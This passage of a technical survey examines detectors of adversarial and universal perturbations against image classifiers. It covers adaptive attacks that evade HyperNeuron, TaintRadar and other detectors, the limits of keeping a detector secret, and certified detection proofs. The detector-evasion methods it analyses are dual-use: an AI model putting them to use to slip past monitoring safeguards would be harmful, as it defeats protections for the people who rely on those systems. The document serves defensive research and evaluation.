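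A defender could instead use a memory to find the part that unrelated images share. Suppose a mask changes each pixel by 10, while pixel values in clean images have a standard deviation of 50. Averaging 100 independent perturbed images reduces the random variation to 5, and averaging 2,500 reduces it to 1. After subtracting the average of clean images, the defender would have a good estimate of the mask and could use it in the known-pattern test. If only 1% of the images carried the mask, the signal in the average would be 100 times weaker and the defender would need 10,000 times as many images. Grouping images by account or source would therefore help. With a fixed camera, however, the average would also contain the background and any dirt on the lens, which would be hard to separate from a mask.

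## Attackers who know the detector

Nearly all the detection rates given so far come from tests against attackers who ignored the detector. An attacker who knows about it tries to cause an error while keeping the detector's score below its threshold. Such an attack is called adaptive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence has been completely specified, using any knowledge of it and limited only by the rules of the test, such as the perturbation budget. If the defender then changes the detector, the attacker may adapt to the new version, so the earlier test doesn't show how well the new version resists adaptive attacks.

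### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three levels of knowledge:

- An attacker with zero knowledge has the protected network but doesn't know that it has a detector.
- An attacker with limited knowledge knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data.
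- An attacker with perfect knowledge has all the parameters of both the network and the detector.

A detector that fails against an attacker unaware of it also fails against better-informed attackers, because they can use the same attack. A detector that withstands every fully informed attacker also withstands less informed ones. Passing tests against unaware attackers is therefore only a minimum requirement.

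Carlini and Wagner illustrate this with a detector for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It worked well by flagging images that differed from the average in directions in which clean images hardly vary. They found that these directions were mostly pixels along the edge of the picture, which are almost always black in MNIST. Ordinary attacks change these pixels slightly because nothing discourages it, but an attacker who knows the detector could leave them alone. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures have no blank border, they could detect no difference between clean and adversarial images.

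The detector relied on a feature of existing attacks that had nothing to do with why they worked. A high detection rate against attackers unaware of it could come from such incidental features or from traces that no successful attack can avoid, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

### The record of published detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against per-input perturbations, and attackers with full knowledge of the defense defeated all ten. They measured how difficult each attack was by the average Euclidean length of the perturbation needed to fool the network. The table shows three of the detectors.

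| What the detector used | Images | Detection rate, unaware attack | Change needed without detector | Change needed with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extra output class for adversarial images | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| A second network trained on internal activations | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Disagreement between randomised runs of the network | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

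The detector that uses an extra output class caught nearly every attack that didn't account for it, but an attacker who knew about it needed a change only 10% larger. The detector that uses a second network caught 99% of examples from simpler attacks but did much worse against a stronger one, even when that attack ignored the detector. A change of 3.68 on MNIST is close to visible, but the changes on CIFAR-10 remained imperceptible for every detector.

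After 2017, more researchers began to include adaptive attacks in their own tests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences whose designers had attempted such tests, and circumvented them all. No single strategy would have worked on all of them, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need careful tuning for each defence. A paper's claim to have run an adaptive test is therefore weak evidence that its defence works unless the attack was good.

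Rojas (2025) writes in a master's thesis that most detectors either collapse when the attacker has full access or fail to generalise across types of attack. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that detection can remain as difficult as robust classification when the attacker is fully informed. *GraphRectify* (2026) uses detector-aware attacks in its final evaluation for this reason.

Yun and colleagues recently tested their layer-comparison detector against an attack with full access to it. The attack reduced robust accuracy to between 20.7% and 23.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate. Robust accuracy is apparently the share of attacked images that the network still classifies correctly or the detector flags. At the same false-alarm rate, the detector caught at least 84.8% of images from CIFAR-10 attacks made without knowledge of the detector.

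These results don't apply directly to universal perturbations. In Zhou and colleagues' adaptive test, for example, the attacker chooses a separate change for each image in a set while reducing the measured difference between that set and clean images. An attacker using a universal perturbation would have to fool the network and reduce that difference with a single pattern.

### Why universality might handicap the attacker

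Co and colleagues argue that a universal perturbation is hard to hide because of what makes it universal. Their argument can be laid out in four steps:

1. A universal perturbation has to override the content of many different inputs.
2. To do this, it needs a strong effect inside the network that is similar for all of them.
3. A detector can measure such an effect.
4. An attacker who weakens the effect to avoid detection will therefore fool the network less often.

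Even without experiments, there is some reason to think that evading a detector is harder with a universal perturbation than with a separate perturbation for each image. An attacker who perturbs 1,000 colour images of 224 by 224 pixels separately can choose 150,528 values for each one, but a universal perturbation has to fool the network and evade the detector on all 1,000 images with the same 150,528 values.

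Whether a perturbation must override many different inputs depends on what the attacker wants. *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes patterns that move images from one chosen class to another. An attacker who only wants a vehicle to misread stop signs needs a pattern that works on stop signs, which are much more alike than ImageNet photographs. A fixed security camera also makes the task easier, because its background hardly changes. In both cases the attacker can still compute the pattern beforehand and reuse it.

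With patches, an attacker can also give up universality to avoid a detector that relies on it. In experiments by Li and colleagues, large patches made from a single image succeeded in every attempt, and those made from 16 images succeeded in 99.5% of attempts. SentiNet, which tests a suspicious region on other pictures, detected far fewer of the single-image patches than of the 16-image ones.

The claim that a universal perturbation needs a strong common effect has better support. Zhang and colleagues found that targeted perturbations dominate the images they are added to, though untargeted ones do so less. However, a strong effect on the output may be the sum of many weak effects inside the network.

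### A strong effect that the detector doesn't measure

A detector measures one or a few statistics, and a perturbation can strongly affect the network without changing those statistics much. Suppose a layer has 1,024 feature maps whose average activations vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The next layer adds half of these averages and subtracts the other half. A perturbation raises every average in the first half by 0.3 and lowers every one in the second half by 0.3.

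On clean images, the total has a standard deviation of √1,024 = 32. The mask shifts it by 1,024 × 0.3 = 307, or 9.6 standard deviations. But HyperNeuron's score depends only on the highest z-scores in the layer. The mask raises the average of the top 1% from about 2.67 to 2.78. This increase is smaller than the random variation between clean images, which is about 0.14, so HyperNeuron would flag only about a fifth of the masked images at a 5% false-alarm rate.

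Real feature maps are not independent, so this example doesn't predict HyperNeuron's actual performance. It shows that the third step of the argument requires an effect that is both strong and present where the detector measures it. An informed attacker can choose the pattern after the defender has chosen the statistic. A detector that monitored the total would catch this mask easily, but a deep network computes a vast number of such totals.

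The defender can partly counter such attacks by pooling evidence across frames. If a detector flags 20% of masked frames and 5% of clean ones, 100 masked frames would cause about 20 alarms. The chance of at least 20 alarms in 100 clean frames, spaced far enough apart to be independent, is only about 1 in 10 million. To evade pooling, the attacker must bring scores almost down to their usual level, which is a stricter requirement than keeping most of them below a threshold.

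The last step of the argument, that evading the detector lowers the fooling rate, is partly true by definition. Having to evade the detector can only narrow the attacker's choice of patterns, so it can't raise the highest fooling rate available. The dispute is about how much it lowers that rate. Co and colleagues support their claim of a trade-off partly by showing that masks with high fooling rates also tended to be easy to detect. But most of those masks came from attackers who weren't trying to evade HyperNeuron, so the trend doesn't show the best that an informed attacker could do.

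An attacker may also be able to evade the detector by accepting other tradeoffs, such as a larger perturbation budget. Whether this is practical depends on how closely people inspect the inputs. Someone who perturbs a web page has to keep it looking normal, but someone who puts a patch by the roadside may not care whether passers-by notice it.

### The adaptive test of HyperNeuron

Co and colleagues ran the most direct test of the trade-off. They computed masks for ResNet50 with an objective that rewarded errors and penalised mean activations in block 3.0 that exceeded their clean averages. HyperNeuron monitors this block for masks, and in this test its threshold allowed a 5% false-alarm rate.

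On average, these adaptive masks recovered 53% of the success that an ordinary mask would have had with no defence. If an ordinary mask fools the undefended network on 80% of images, about the average in the other experiments, an adaptive mask would fool it undetected on about 42%. Masks made without knowledge of the detector fooled the network undetected on 14.4% of images, or 18% of their undefended success. Knowing the detector therefore roughly tripled the rate of undetected success, although the comparison is approximate because the averages cover different sets of masks.

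The adaptive masks also fooled the undefended network significantly less often than ordinary masks did. This supports the claim that evading the detector weakens the attack, at least for the attack Co and colleagues tried. They conclude that HyperNeuron still mitigates a large part of the attack, but an undetected success rate of around 42% would be unacceptable in most systems that need protection.

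The test may have understated how strong the attack could be. The attack's objective penalised every mean activation above the clean average, whereas HyperNeuron allows for normal variation and flags an image only if its highest z-scores are unusually large. The attack may have lost fooling power by suppressing activations that would never have caused an alarm. An objective that matched the detector more closely might recover more than 53%.

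The success rate could also be exaggerated because Co and colleagues computed and tested the masks on the same 50,000 validation images, so the masks may have been fitted to those images. This effect is probably small, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained patterns from 10,000 images that worked well on 50,000 others. But those patterns only had to fool a network, and evading a detector may generalise less well.

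The test also left out the combination of detectors Co and colleagues recommend using in practice. The objective covered only block 3.0, while the full system also monitors the standard deviation in block 4.2. The block 4.2 detector caught few ordinary masks, but a mask that has less effect in the middle of the network might have to cause a larger disturbance near the end. If so, running both detectors would help more against adaptive masks than against ordinary ones. An attacker who took both detectors into account might reduce this benefit, but the published experiment does not show by how much.

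Co and colleagues also did not test an adaptive patch, so the 11.1% undetected success rate of patches against HyperNeuron applies only to attackers who don't know about the detector. The omission matters because patches are the easiest universal perturbations to use in the physical world.

### The locally optimal test against informed attackers

Results for the locally optimal test are less favourable to the defender. Goel found that universal perturbations designed with knowledge of the detector could evade it and still make the classifier produce the attacker's chosen label at a high rate. Having to use one perturbation across many inputs evidently didn't prevent this, although it should have been an especially large handicap because forcing a chosen label is harder than causing any error.

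Goel and Moulin had earlier measured a trade-off between evasion and fooling rate, but they varied only the strength of the patterns. Their measurements therefore show little about an informed attacker, who can also change a pattern's shape.

The test is vulnerable, probably because it computes only one correlation for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so its score depends on at most 1,000 of the 150,528 independent directions in which a colour image can change. Changes in the other directions don't affect the score. Most of those directions are useless to an attacker too, but Goel's result shows that enough of them are useful for an attack to succeed.

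HyperNeuron's statistic is harder to avoid in this way because it uses activations that depend on the image through many layers of the protected network. A change that fools the network has to pass through these layers, whereas the locally optimal test uses a separate model of pixel values. This may explain why adaptive masks lost much of their ability to fool the network when they also had to evade HyperNeuron. But the two experiments had different goals and attacks, so they don't establish that HyperNeuron is more robust.

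### Informed attacks on TaintRadar

Li and colleagues tested their patch detector, TaintRadar, against attackers with full knowledge of it. TaintRadar has to locate the region responsible for a prediction before covering it, so they made patches to both fool the network and lead TaintRadar to the wrong region. They varied the weight given to each goal, made 25 patches for each setting and applied them to 400 images. As the estimated region moved away from the patch, the patch fooled the network less often. With TaintRadar running, the attack success rate stayed below 10% at every setting. Two other attacks on the estimated region gave similar results.

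Li and colleagues also tested an attack on TaintRadar's final decision, which depends on how far the predicted label falls in the ranking after TaintRadar covers the suspicious region. They chose target labels that the network already ranked highly for the original images, so that the predicted label would fall less. They tested both universal patches and patches intended for images of a single class.

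| Patch | Successful attacks | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | 766 of 800 | 91.8% |
| For images of one class | 789 | 68.4% |

This comparison supports the idea that universal attacks are harder to hide from the detector. Only 8% of successful universal attacks escaped detection, compared with 32% of successful attacks aimed at one class. An attacker who needs errors in only one kind of scene therefore has a considerably better chance of escaping detection.

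But TaintRadar's robustness is less certain than these results suggest. It converts maps to yes-or-no masks, finds where they overlap and compares rankings. These operations give little or no useful gradient, so a gradient-based attack may fail even if a good pattern exists. The ranking test changed the choice of target label but did not optimise the patch against TaintRadar's complete decision. Li and colleagues showed that several reasonable attacks fail, which is useful evidence, but a better attack might succeed.

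### What a failed attack proves

Let r(a) be the undetected success rate of an attack a. The risk from a fully informed attacker is the highest rate that any attack within the budget can achieve:

R = maxₐ r(a)

Researchers can test only some of the possible attacks. Each result shows that R is at least r(a), but only a proof can give an upper limit, no matter how many attacks fail. The 53% recovered against HyperNeuron is therefore a minimum for an informed attacker under the same conditions, although reusing the images may have inflated it.

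Carlini and Wagner's tests of the randomised detector show how much a detector's apparent robustness can depend on the design of the attack. Their first informed attack combined the network and the detector into one objective, an approach that had worked against other detectors, but the randomised detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. They found that the objective was badly suited to the optimisation algorithm. With a revised objective, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

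When an attack fails, several checks help to show whether the detector is robust or the attack is weak. *Learning to Verify* recommends attacking each detector directly, verifying that the perturbations stay within the budget and reporting how often they fool the classifier. Yun and colleagues used smooth approximations for parts of their detector that could block gradients. They also tried a gradient-free attack that relies on up to 1,000 queries to the classifier.

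Another precaution is to run several attacks and count an image as vulnerable if any of them succeeds, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends. For universal perturbations, a tester has to decide how many patterns the attacker may use before combining results this way. Suppose that pattern A succeeds on images 1 to 4 out of 10 and pattern B on images 4 to 7. Each has a success rate of 40%, but together they cover 70% of the images. An attacker who sticks a single pattern on a camera lens can achieve only 40%. The 70% figure applies to an attacker who can switch patterns and knows which one to use for each image.

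Carlini and Wagner recommend that researchers report the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1% or less, but Co and colleagues ran their adaptive test at 5%. A live camera may need a rate thousands of times lower. That would require a higher threshold, which would give an attacker more room because activations could rise further before causing an alarm.

### Keeping the detector secret

An operator might keep the detector secret, because an attacker cannot directly optimise a perturbation against an unknown detector. Akhtar and colleagues count this as an advantage of the Perturbation Rectifying Network, because a defender can train the rectifier and detector privately even if the protected network is public. They acknowledge that an attacker who obtained the rectifier could mount stronger attacks against it and the network together, but say that their detector would catch stronger perturbations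 more easily. This is an assumption, because they tested only attackers unaware of the defence, and a stronger attack doesn't have to use a larger perturbation.

Keeping the detector secret is most plausible against an attacker who can reach the system only through the physical world. A person who puts up a sticker beside a road may never learn whether a passing car's detector flagged it. Without that feedback, the attacker has to guess which detector the car uses and cannot tell whether the pattern needs improving.

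Keeping a detector secret may not protect it, because attackers can build their own version. Carlini and Wagner split a training set in half between a defender and an attacker. For a detector that used an extra output class, the attacker trained a substitute and computed adversarial images against it. These images succeeded against the defender's version 98% of the time, with an average change only 4% larger than the same kind of attack needed without a detector. For another detector, which estimated how typical an image's internal activations were, the attacker needed only 5% of the training data, and the changes were no larger than with full access.

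HyperNeuron would be hard to keep secret for similar reasons. Its performance hardly depends on which clean images the defender uses for the baseline, so an attacker with the network and suitable photographs could make a close copy of the detector. The choice of block and statistic adds little secrecy, because Co and colleagues considered only 32 combinations.

Universal perturbations increase the damage from a leak, because an attacker who obtains the detector once can compute a pattern and reuse or share it. Detectors also run on cars and cameras, and people who have these devices may take them apart. Operators have little reason to publish a detector's parameters, and keeping them secret may delay an attack. But a test that assumes secrecy does not measure how the system would perform after a leak.

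### Randomising the detector

Randomisation keeps part of the decision unpredictable even when the attacker knows the design and all the parameters. For each input, the system makes random choices, such as adding noise or switching off some of the network's units. The attacker then needs a perturbation that works for most of the possible choices.

The most effective detector in Carlini and Wagner's experiments ran the network repeatedly with different, randomly chosen units switched off and flagged images whose predictions varied too much. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who knew about the detector needed a change about five times larger than without it. The change was still imperceptible, but Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector of the ten that was not completely broken. They explain that the random choices make attacking a network with full access nearly as hard as attacking an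 unknown one.

Goel's results support the same conclusion for universal perturbations. He tried several ways of randomising the defence. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image, protected best against informed attacks.

Randomisation may help less against universal perturbations than against per-input ones. A universal perturbation already has to work on many images, and it often works on networks other than the one it was computed for, so surviving random changes as well may not be much harder. Xu and Singh's robust patterns, for example, often survived transformations they were not trained on. Carlini and Wagner's fivefold increase applies to per-input attacks, which are often fragile to begin with, so it may overstate the benefit against universal ones.

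On the other hand, an attacker who reuses a pattern faces a new random choice of detector each time. Suppose that a system has four detectors and chooses one at random for every frame. A pattern that evades three of them but always triggers the fourth has a 94% chance of causing at least one alarm in ten frames. False alarms also accumulate over frames. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame, ten independent clean frames would cause at least one alarm 40% of the time, compared with 1% at a rate of 0.1%. Running all four detectors on every frame would catch the pattern on the first frame, so the main benefit of choosing one at random is less computation.

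Randomisation that needs many runs of the network is much slower. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs per image for their randomised detector. ResNet50 took 1.2 ms per image in HyperNeuron's timing test, so 30 runs would take about 35 ms, longer than the interval between frames at 30 frames a second. Randomized smoothing takes seconds per image. A cascade would save time, but an informed attacker would then only need to evade its fast first test.

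## What can be proved about detection

Failed attacks can't show that a detector is secure, so some researchers have looked for proofs. Their results suggest that a claim of robust detection is stronger than it looks, and that guarantees are so far practical only for perturbations much smaller than the universal ones in use.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a classifier robust up to a distance of ε/2 can be built from any detector robust up to ε. This limits how much easier it can be to detect that an image has been altered than to label it correctly.

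In this theorem, a detector is a network that either labels an image or rejects it. It is robust on a clean image if it labels that image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of it. The classifier handles a possibly perturbed image x̂ as follows:

1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector returns a label, the classifier outputs that label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches for an image within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and outputs the label of that image.
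3. If there is no such image, it outputs a random label.

If an attacker moves a clean image x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂, the search for an accepted image within ε/2 of x̂ must succeed, because x is such an image. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 from x̂ and therefore at most ε from x. Since the detector is robust up to ε and accepts the image found, it must label that image correctly.

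For example, if images were points on a line, a clean dog could be at 0 and a clean cat at 10. The detector labels everything up to 1 "dog" and everything from 9 "cat", and rejects the rest, so it is robust up to ε = 8. If an attacker moves the dog to 4, the search covers 0 to 8, where every accepted point is a dog. If the attacker could move it to 6, the search would cover 2 to 10 and might return "cat". Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes have the same property, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

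The search is far too slow to use with a deep network, but it needs no additional training data. Tramèr argues that current robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power, since adversarial training already achieves 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. A much more robust classifier would therefore be surprising even if it were very slow. This argument is based on experience, and Tramèr acknowledges that the question is open.

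The theorem also has a converse. A classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector that is robust up to ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it. This means it also rejects the clean images on which the classifier isn't robust.

### Checking published claims

The theorem provides a plausibility check for detectors. The share of images on which a detector is robust is at least

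1 − (clean error + false-alarm rate + miss rate)

One CIFAR-10 detector had a clean error of 5%, a false-alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of 19% for attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 4. These figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%, which in turn implies that a classifier with the same robust accuracy exists at a budget of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of achieved 10% at that budget.

Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results for 12 of them implied a more robust classifier than any known. Feature squeezing's ImageNet results, for example, implied a classifier with at least 67% robust accuracy, while the best known classifier had 54%. Some of the gaps were small (7% compared with 5% in one case), but most were large. Either these detectors contained an unnoticed breakthrough in classification or their tests were too weak. Tramèr considers weak tests more likely,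 because most of the detectors had not been tested against adaptive attacks.

Results with proofs fit the theorem much better. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4, and a certified detector achieved 37% at a budget of 8.

### Whether the theorem covers universal perturbations

HyperNeuron would fail this check if its results held for every perturbation, but Co and colleagues tested it on fixed patterns, which is a much weaker test. With both detectors running, the system accepts and correctly labels 72.9% of clean images, and 13.5% of masked images fool it undetected. That gives a robust accuracy of at least 59% for masks with a budget of 10. If this held for every perturbation, it would imply a classifier with 59% robust accuracy at a budget of 5, where the best ImageNet classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 30%.

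Let e(x, δ) be 1 if x + δ fools the network undetected, and 0 otherwise. The two kinds of attacker then achieve these rates:

- per-input: the average over x of [ maxδ e(x, δ) ]
- universal: maxδ [ the average over x of e(x, δ) ]

A per-input attacker chooses the best δ for each image, whereas a universal attacker chooses one δ for all of them. The universal attacker's success rate can never be higher than the per-input attacker's, and it can be much lower. For example, if each of four patterns works on only one of four images, and each on a different one, the per-input rate is 100% and the universal rate is 25%. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) makes the same distinction between attackers for training classifiers.

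Tramèr's theorem uses the per-input rate, and whether it has a universal version appears to be an open question. The following argument is an analysis of his proof, not an established result. Suppose an attacker adds the same pattern δ to every image. The classifier then searches for an accepted image x + δ + η, where the correction η varies from image to image. The total change, δ + η, therefore varies too, so a guarantee about fixed patterns does not cover it. The detector could mislabel every image the search finds without violating its guarantee.

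A limited version survives if the attacker must choose from K known patterns, each no longer than ε/2. The classifier can try subtracting each of them in turn. Subtracting the right pattern recovers the clean image, and subtracting a wrong one leaves the difference between two known patterns, which is itself a fixed pattern no longer than ε. If the detector fails on a share α of clean images and each fixed pattern fools it undetected on at most a share β, the classifier's error is at most

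α + Kβ

With α = 5%, β = 1% and five patterns, the limit is 10%. With 100 patterns, it exceeds 100% and is useless. Tramèr's construction therefore gives no strong reason to doubt a detector whose developers claim only that it catches universal perturbations. If they claimed that it caught all small perturbations, the full check would apply.

It would also be less surprising to find a classifier that is robust to universal perturbations than one that is robust to per-input perturbations. In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) found that adversarial training prevents universal perturbations more effectively than per-input ones.

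The theorem does not cover patches either, because the size of a patch doesn't behave like a distance. The proof needs two small changes to add up to a change of limited size, but if one change alters a small square in one corner of an image and the next alters a small square in the opposite corner, no small patch covers both.

Sampling is enough to give a guarantee for a single pattern chosen in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, its undetected success rate on 50,000 random images is within 0.6 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence. For a million patterns tested on the same images, the uncertainty grows only to 1.3 points for all of them together. But there are 2^150,528 patterns that add or subtract 10 at each of 150,528 pixel values. For that many, the uncertainty exceeds 100 points, even if someone could run the tests. A guarantee against every such pattern therefore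 has to use some knowledge of the network.

### Rejecting small margins

The certified detector that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026 relies on how fast the network's outputs can change. A network is L-Lipschitz if moving an image by a distance d changes its class scores by at most Ld in Euclidean length. The margin q is the highest score minus the second highest.

Suppose that a perturbation of length at most ε changes the label from "dog" to "cat". The dog score was at least q(x) above the cat score, and now the cat score is at least q(x̂) above the dog score. The difference between the two scores has therefore changed by at least q(x) + q(x̂). The list of scores can change by at most Lε, and this has the greatest effect on the difference when one score falls and the other rises by Lε/√2 each. The difference then changes by √2Lε, so

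q(x) + q(x̂) ≤ √2Lε

A running system has no access to q(x), but a margin is never negative, so the margin of the perturbed image is at most √2Lε. A detector that rejects every image with a margin at or below that threshold catches every successful attack within the budget, regardless of how the attacker computed the perturbation or what he knows about the detector.

With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.71. Suppose a clean image has a dog score of 2.00 and a cat score of 1.80. At worst, an attacker can lower the dog score to 1.65 and raise the cat score to 2.15. The new margin is 0.51 (calculated from the unrounded scores), so the detector rejects the image. A clean image with a margin of 0.9 is safe, because no perturbation within the budget can change its label. The detector also rejects any clean image with a margin of 0.6, whether or not a perturbation that changes its label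 exists.

A weaker guarantee needs only half the threshold. In a successful attack, x and x̂ can't both have margins above √2Lε/2, because the sum of the margins would violate the inequality. The lower threshold therefore catches every successful attack on a clean image that the detector would accept. It doesn't protect clean images with smaller margins, which an attacker could move to a wrong label with a margin large enough for the detector to accept. Tramèr's theorem has the same factor of two and also counts only clean images that the detector accepts.

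Zhang and colleagues tested the full threshold on SortNet, a network whose design ensures that L = 1. On CIFAR-10, the false-alarm rate was 10.5% at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95.0% at 1. Elsewhere they report 35% to 41% at ε = 0.5, but those figures match their detectors that estimate L. With the weaker guarantee, the false-alarm rate at ε = 1 would be 58.5% instead of 95.0%, because half the threshold for ε = 1 is the full threshold for ε = 0.5.

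They also report that this detector raises fewer false alarms than one that rejects an image when SortNet's certified radius is below ε (31.5% compared with 59.0% at ε = 0.3). By their formulas, the two rules should be identical, since a margin q certifies a radius of q/(√2L). The difference presumably comes from how they computed the radii, so it is weak evidence that the new rule is better.

### When the rate of change is only an estimate

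For most networks, nobody knows a useful value of L, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it separately for each input. The simpler of their two detectors takes an input z and searches within ε for an altered version z′ with a different label. It then calculates

L′ = [ q(z) − q(z′) ] / (√2ε)

and flags z if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2L′ε. Both margins refer to z's label, so q(z′) is negative if the search has changed the label. Substituting L′ into the test reduces it to q(z′) ≤ 0. The detector therefore flags an input when its search can change the label.

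If z is a successful adversarial example, the clean original is a point within ε of it that has a different label. A perfect search would therefore flag every successful attack, but the actual search follows the network's gradients for ten steps and may miss such a point. The other detector also looks for a nearby point with the largest possible margin and uses the distance to it.

A formal certificate still applies to a particular attack if L′ is at least as large as the rate the attack requires. For the simpler detector, that rate is [ q(x) + q(x̂) ] / (√2‖x̂ − x‖). Checking this condition requires the clean image x. Researchers have x in an experiment, but an operator doesn't, so the operator can't tell which attacks the certificate covers.

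The table gives results for SortNet with its known L and for the more elaborate of the two estimating detectors on other networks.

| Network | ε (ℓ2) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Attacks covered by a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet, known L, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 100% | 58.5% | 100% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 100% | 29.9% | 75.0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 100% | 93.6% | 78.8% |
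| VGG16, adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 99.6% | 32.2% | – |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.1 | 100% | 3.6% | 63.0% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1 | 99.3% | 26.6% | 77.5% |

The 100% detection rate on ViT-B/16 was measured against one standard attack, and the certificate covers only 63% of the successful examples. Adversarial training reduces false alarms because it increases the margins of clean images, so fewer of them have a different label nearby.

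The certified share also depends on the attack. On ImageNet at ε = 0.1, an attack designed to maximize the wrong-class margin reduced the share to 11.6%, although the detector still caught 99% of successful examples. Using the highest of several estimates of L raised the share to 92.6%, but doing so also adds false alarms and makes the detector even slower.

### Certified budgets and practical ones

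Zhang and colleagues measure their budgets on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used universal perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 2,000 on the 0–255 scale, as did Akhtar and colleagues. That length is 7.8 on the 0–1 scale, which is 78 times the budget at which ViT-B/16 had 3.6% false alarms and nearly eight times the largest budget tested on ImageNet. The perturbations that Akhtar and colleagues computed with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 were longer still, with ℓ2 lengths of about 9.4 to 11.2 on the 0–1 scale.

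An ℓ2 budget of 0.1 is tiny for an image of this size. It lets an attacker change about 650 of the 150,528 pixel values by one level on the 0–255 scale, or a single value by 25 levels. A mask that changed every value by one level would have an ℓ2 norm of 1.5.

The gap is smaller for CIFAR-10, because its images have only 3,072 values. A mask with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 has a length of at most 2.2, about four times the budget of 0.5 that gave a 93.6% false alarm rate on the ordinary VGG16. Measuring the budget by the largest pixel change doesn't help, because the detector then caught every attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 2 but rejected 90.5% of clean images.

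Better estimates of L can't close this gap on their own. At ε = 1, the strongest attack that Zhang and colleagues tried changed the label of 70.3% of ImageNet images. A detector that rejected every image whose label could change within that distance would reject at least those images even when they were clean. At ε = 7.8, it would probably reject nearly all clean images unless the network were much more robust.

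A certificate limited to universal perturbations could be less demanding. Xu and Singh developed such a certificate for classifiers. Their training method, CITRUS, computes a perturbation for each image in a batch and trains the network to withstand it only on the other images, because a universal perturbation has to fool more than one image. To obtain a bound, the method passes a small range of values around each perturbed image through the network and calculates the range of possible outputs.

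CITRUS, which produces a robust classifier rather than a detector, achieved a certified accuracy of 35.62% under universal perturbations, compared with 1.51% for earlier universal adversarial training. The second figure is low because the verification method can prove very little about the earlier networks, and attacks may fool them on fewer than 98% of images. CITRUS also had up to 10.3% better accuracy on clean images than certified training against per-input attacks. This suggests that protecting against every per-input perturbation sacrifices more clean accuracy than is needed to protect against universal ones.

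### Certified detection of patches

Proofs are simpler for patches, because covering a patch removes its whole effect. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a common method that places a blank square over one part of the image at a time. The squares overlap enough that at least one completely hides any patch of the allowed size, wherever it is. The detector classifies the original image and every covered version, and raises an alarm if any label differs.

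Suppose that a clean image passes this test with the label "stop sign", and an attacker adds a patch that changes the label to "speed limit". One of the squares hides the whole patch. With that square in place, the attacked image is identical to the clean image covered by the same square, so the network labels it "stop sign". This differs from "speed limit", so the detector raises an alarm. The argument works for any pattern inside the patch, universal or not, and does not depend on a bound on how fast the network's outputs change.

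The guarantee covers only clean images that pass the test. If covering the middle of a clean stop sign changes its label, the detector raises a false alarm, and an attacker may be able to find a patch that makes all the versions agree on a wrong label. Larger patches require larger squares, which hide more of the object and leave fewer images with a guarantee. The proof also assumes only one patch per image.

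On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 36 square masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough for at least one to cover a 32 by 32 patch completely, wherever it is. Testing each masked image and the original takes 37 runs of the network, or about 44 ms at ResNet50's speed in the HyperNeuron timing test. The patches that cover 16% of the image in HyperNeuron's tests would be about 90 pixels wide at this image size, so each mask would have to hide more than 16% of the image.

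*CrossCert* also addresses patches that trigger an alarm without fooling the network. It combines two methods that try to recover the correct label despite a patch. One can classify many small pieces of the image and take a vote. If a patch can touch at most two pieces and the vote is five to none for "panda", the attacker can reduce the lead to three to two but can't change the result. The other covers two square regions at a time, so that one square can hide the patch while the other tests whether the remaining image gives a consistent label.

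*CrossCert* returns the label from one of two methods and uses the other to decide whether to raise an alarm. For some images, it can prove that no patch of the allowed size will change the label or cause an alarm. Zhou and colleagues call this "unwavering" certification and achieved it on up to 44.68% of ImageNet images and 78.75% of CIFAR-10 images. On those images, an attacker can't use a patch of that size to force a system into its fallback mode. The tradeoff is that *CrossCert* certified detection on slightly fewer images than ViP, the best detector in the comparison.

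### Treating the perturbation as an unknown

The likelihood-ratio test for a known pattern can be adapted to unknown perturbations. *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani, 2021) does this by estimating the class and the perturbation together. In its main model, each class has a known average image, each pixel has independent Gaussian noise, and the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε. For each class, the test subtracts the average image and shrinks each pixel's difference toward zero by up to ε, the most the attacker could have caused. It then chooses the class with the smallest remaining sum of squares.

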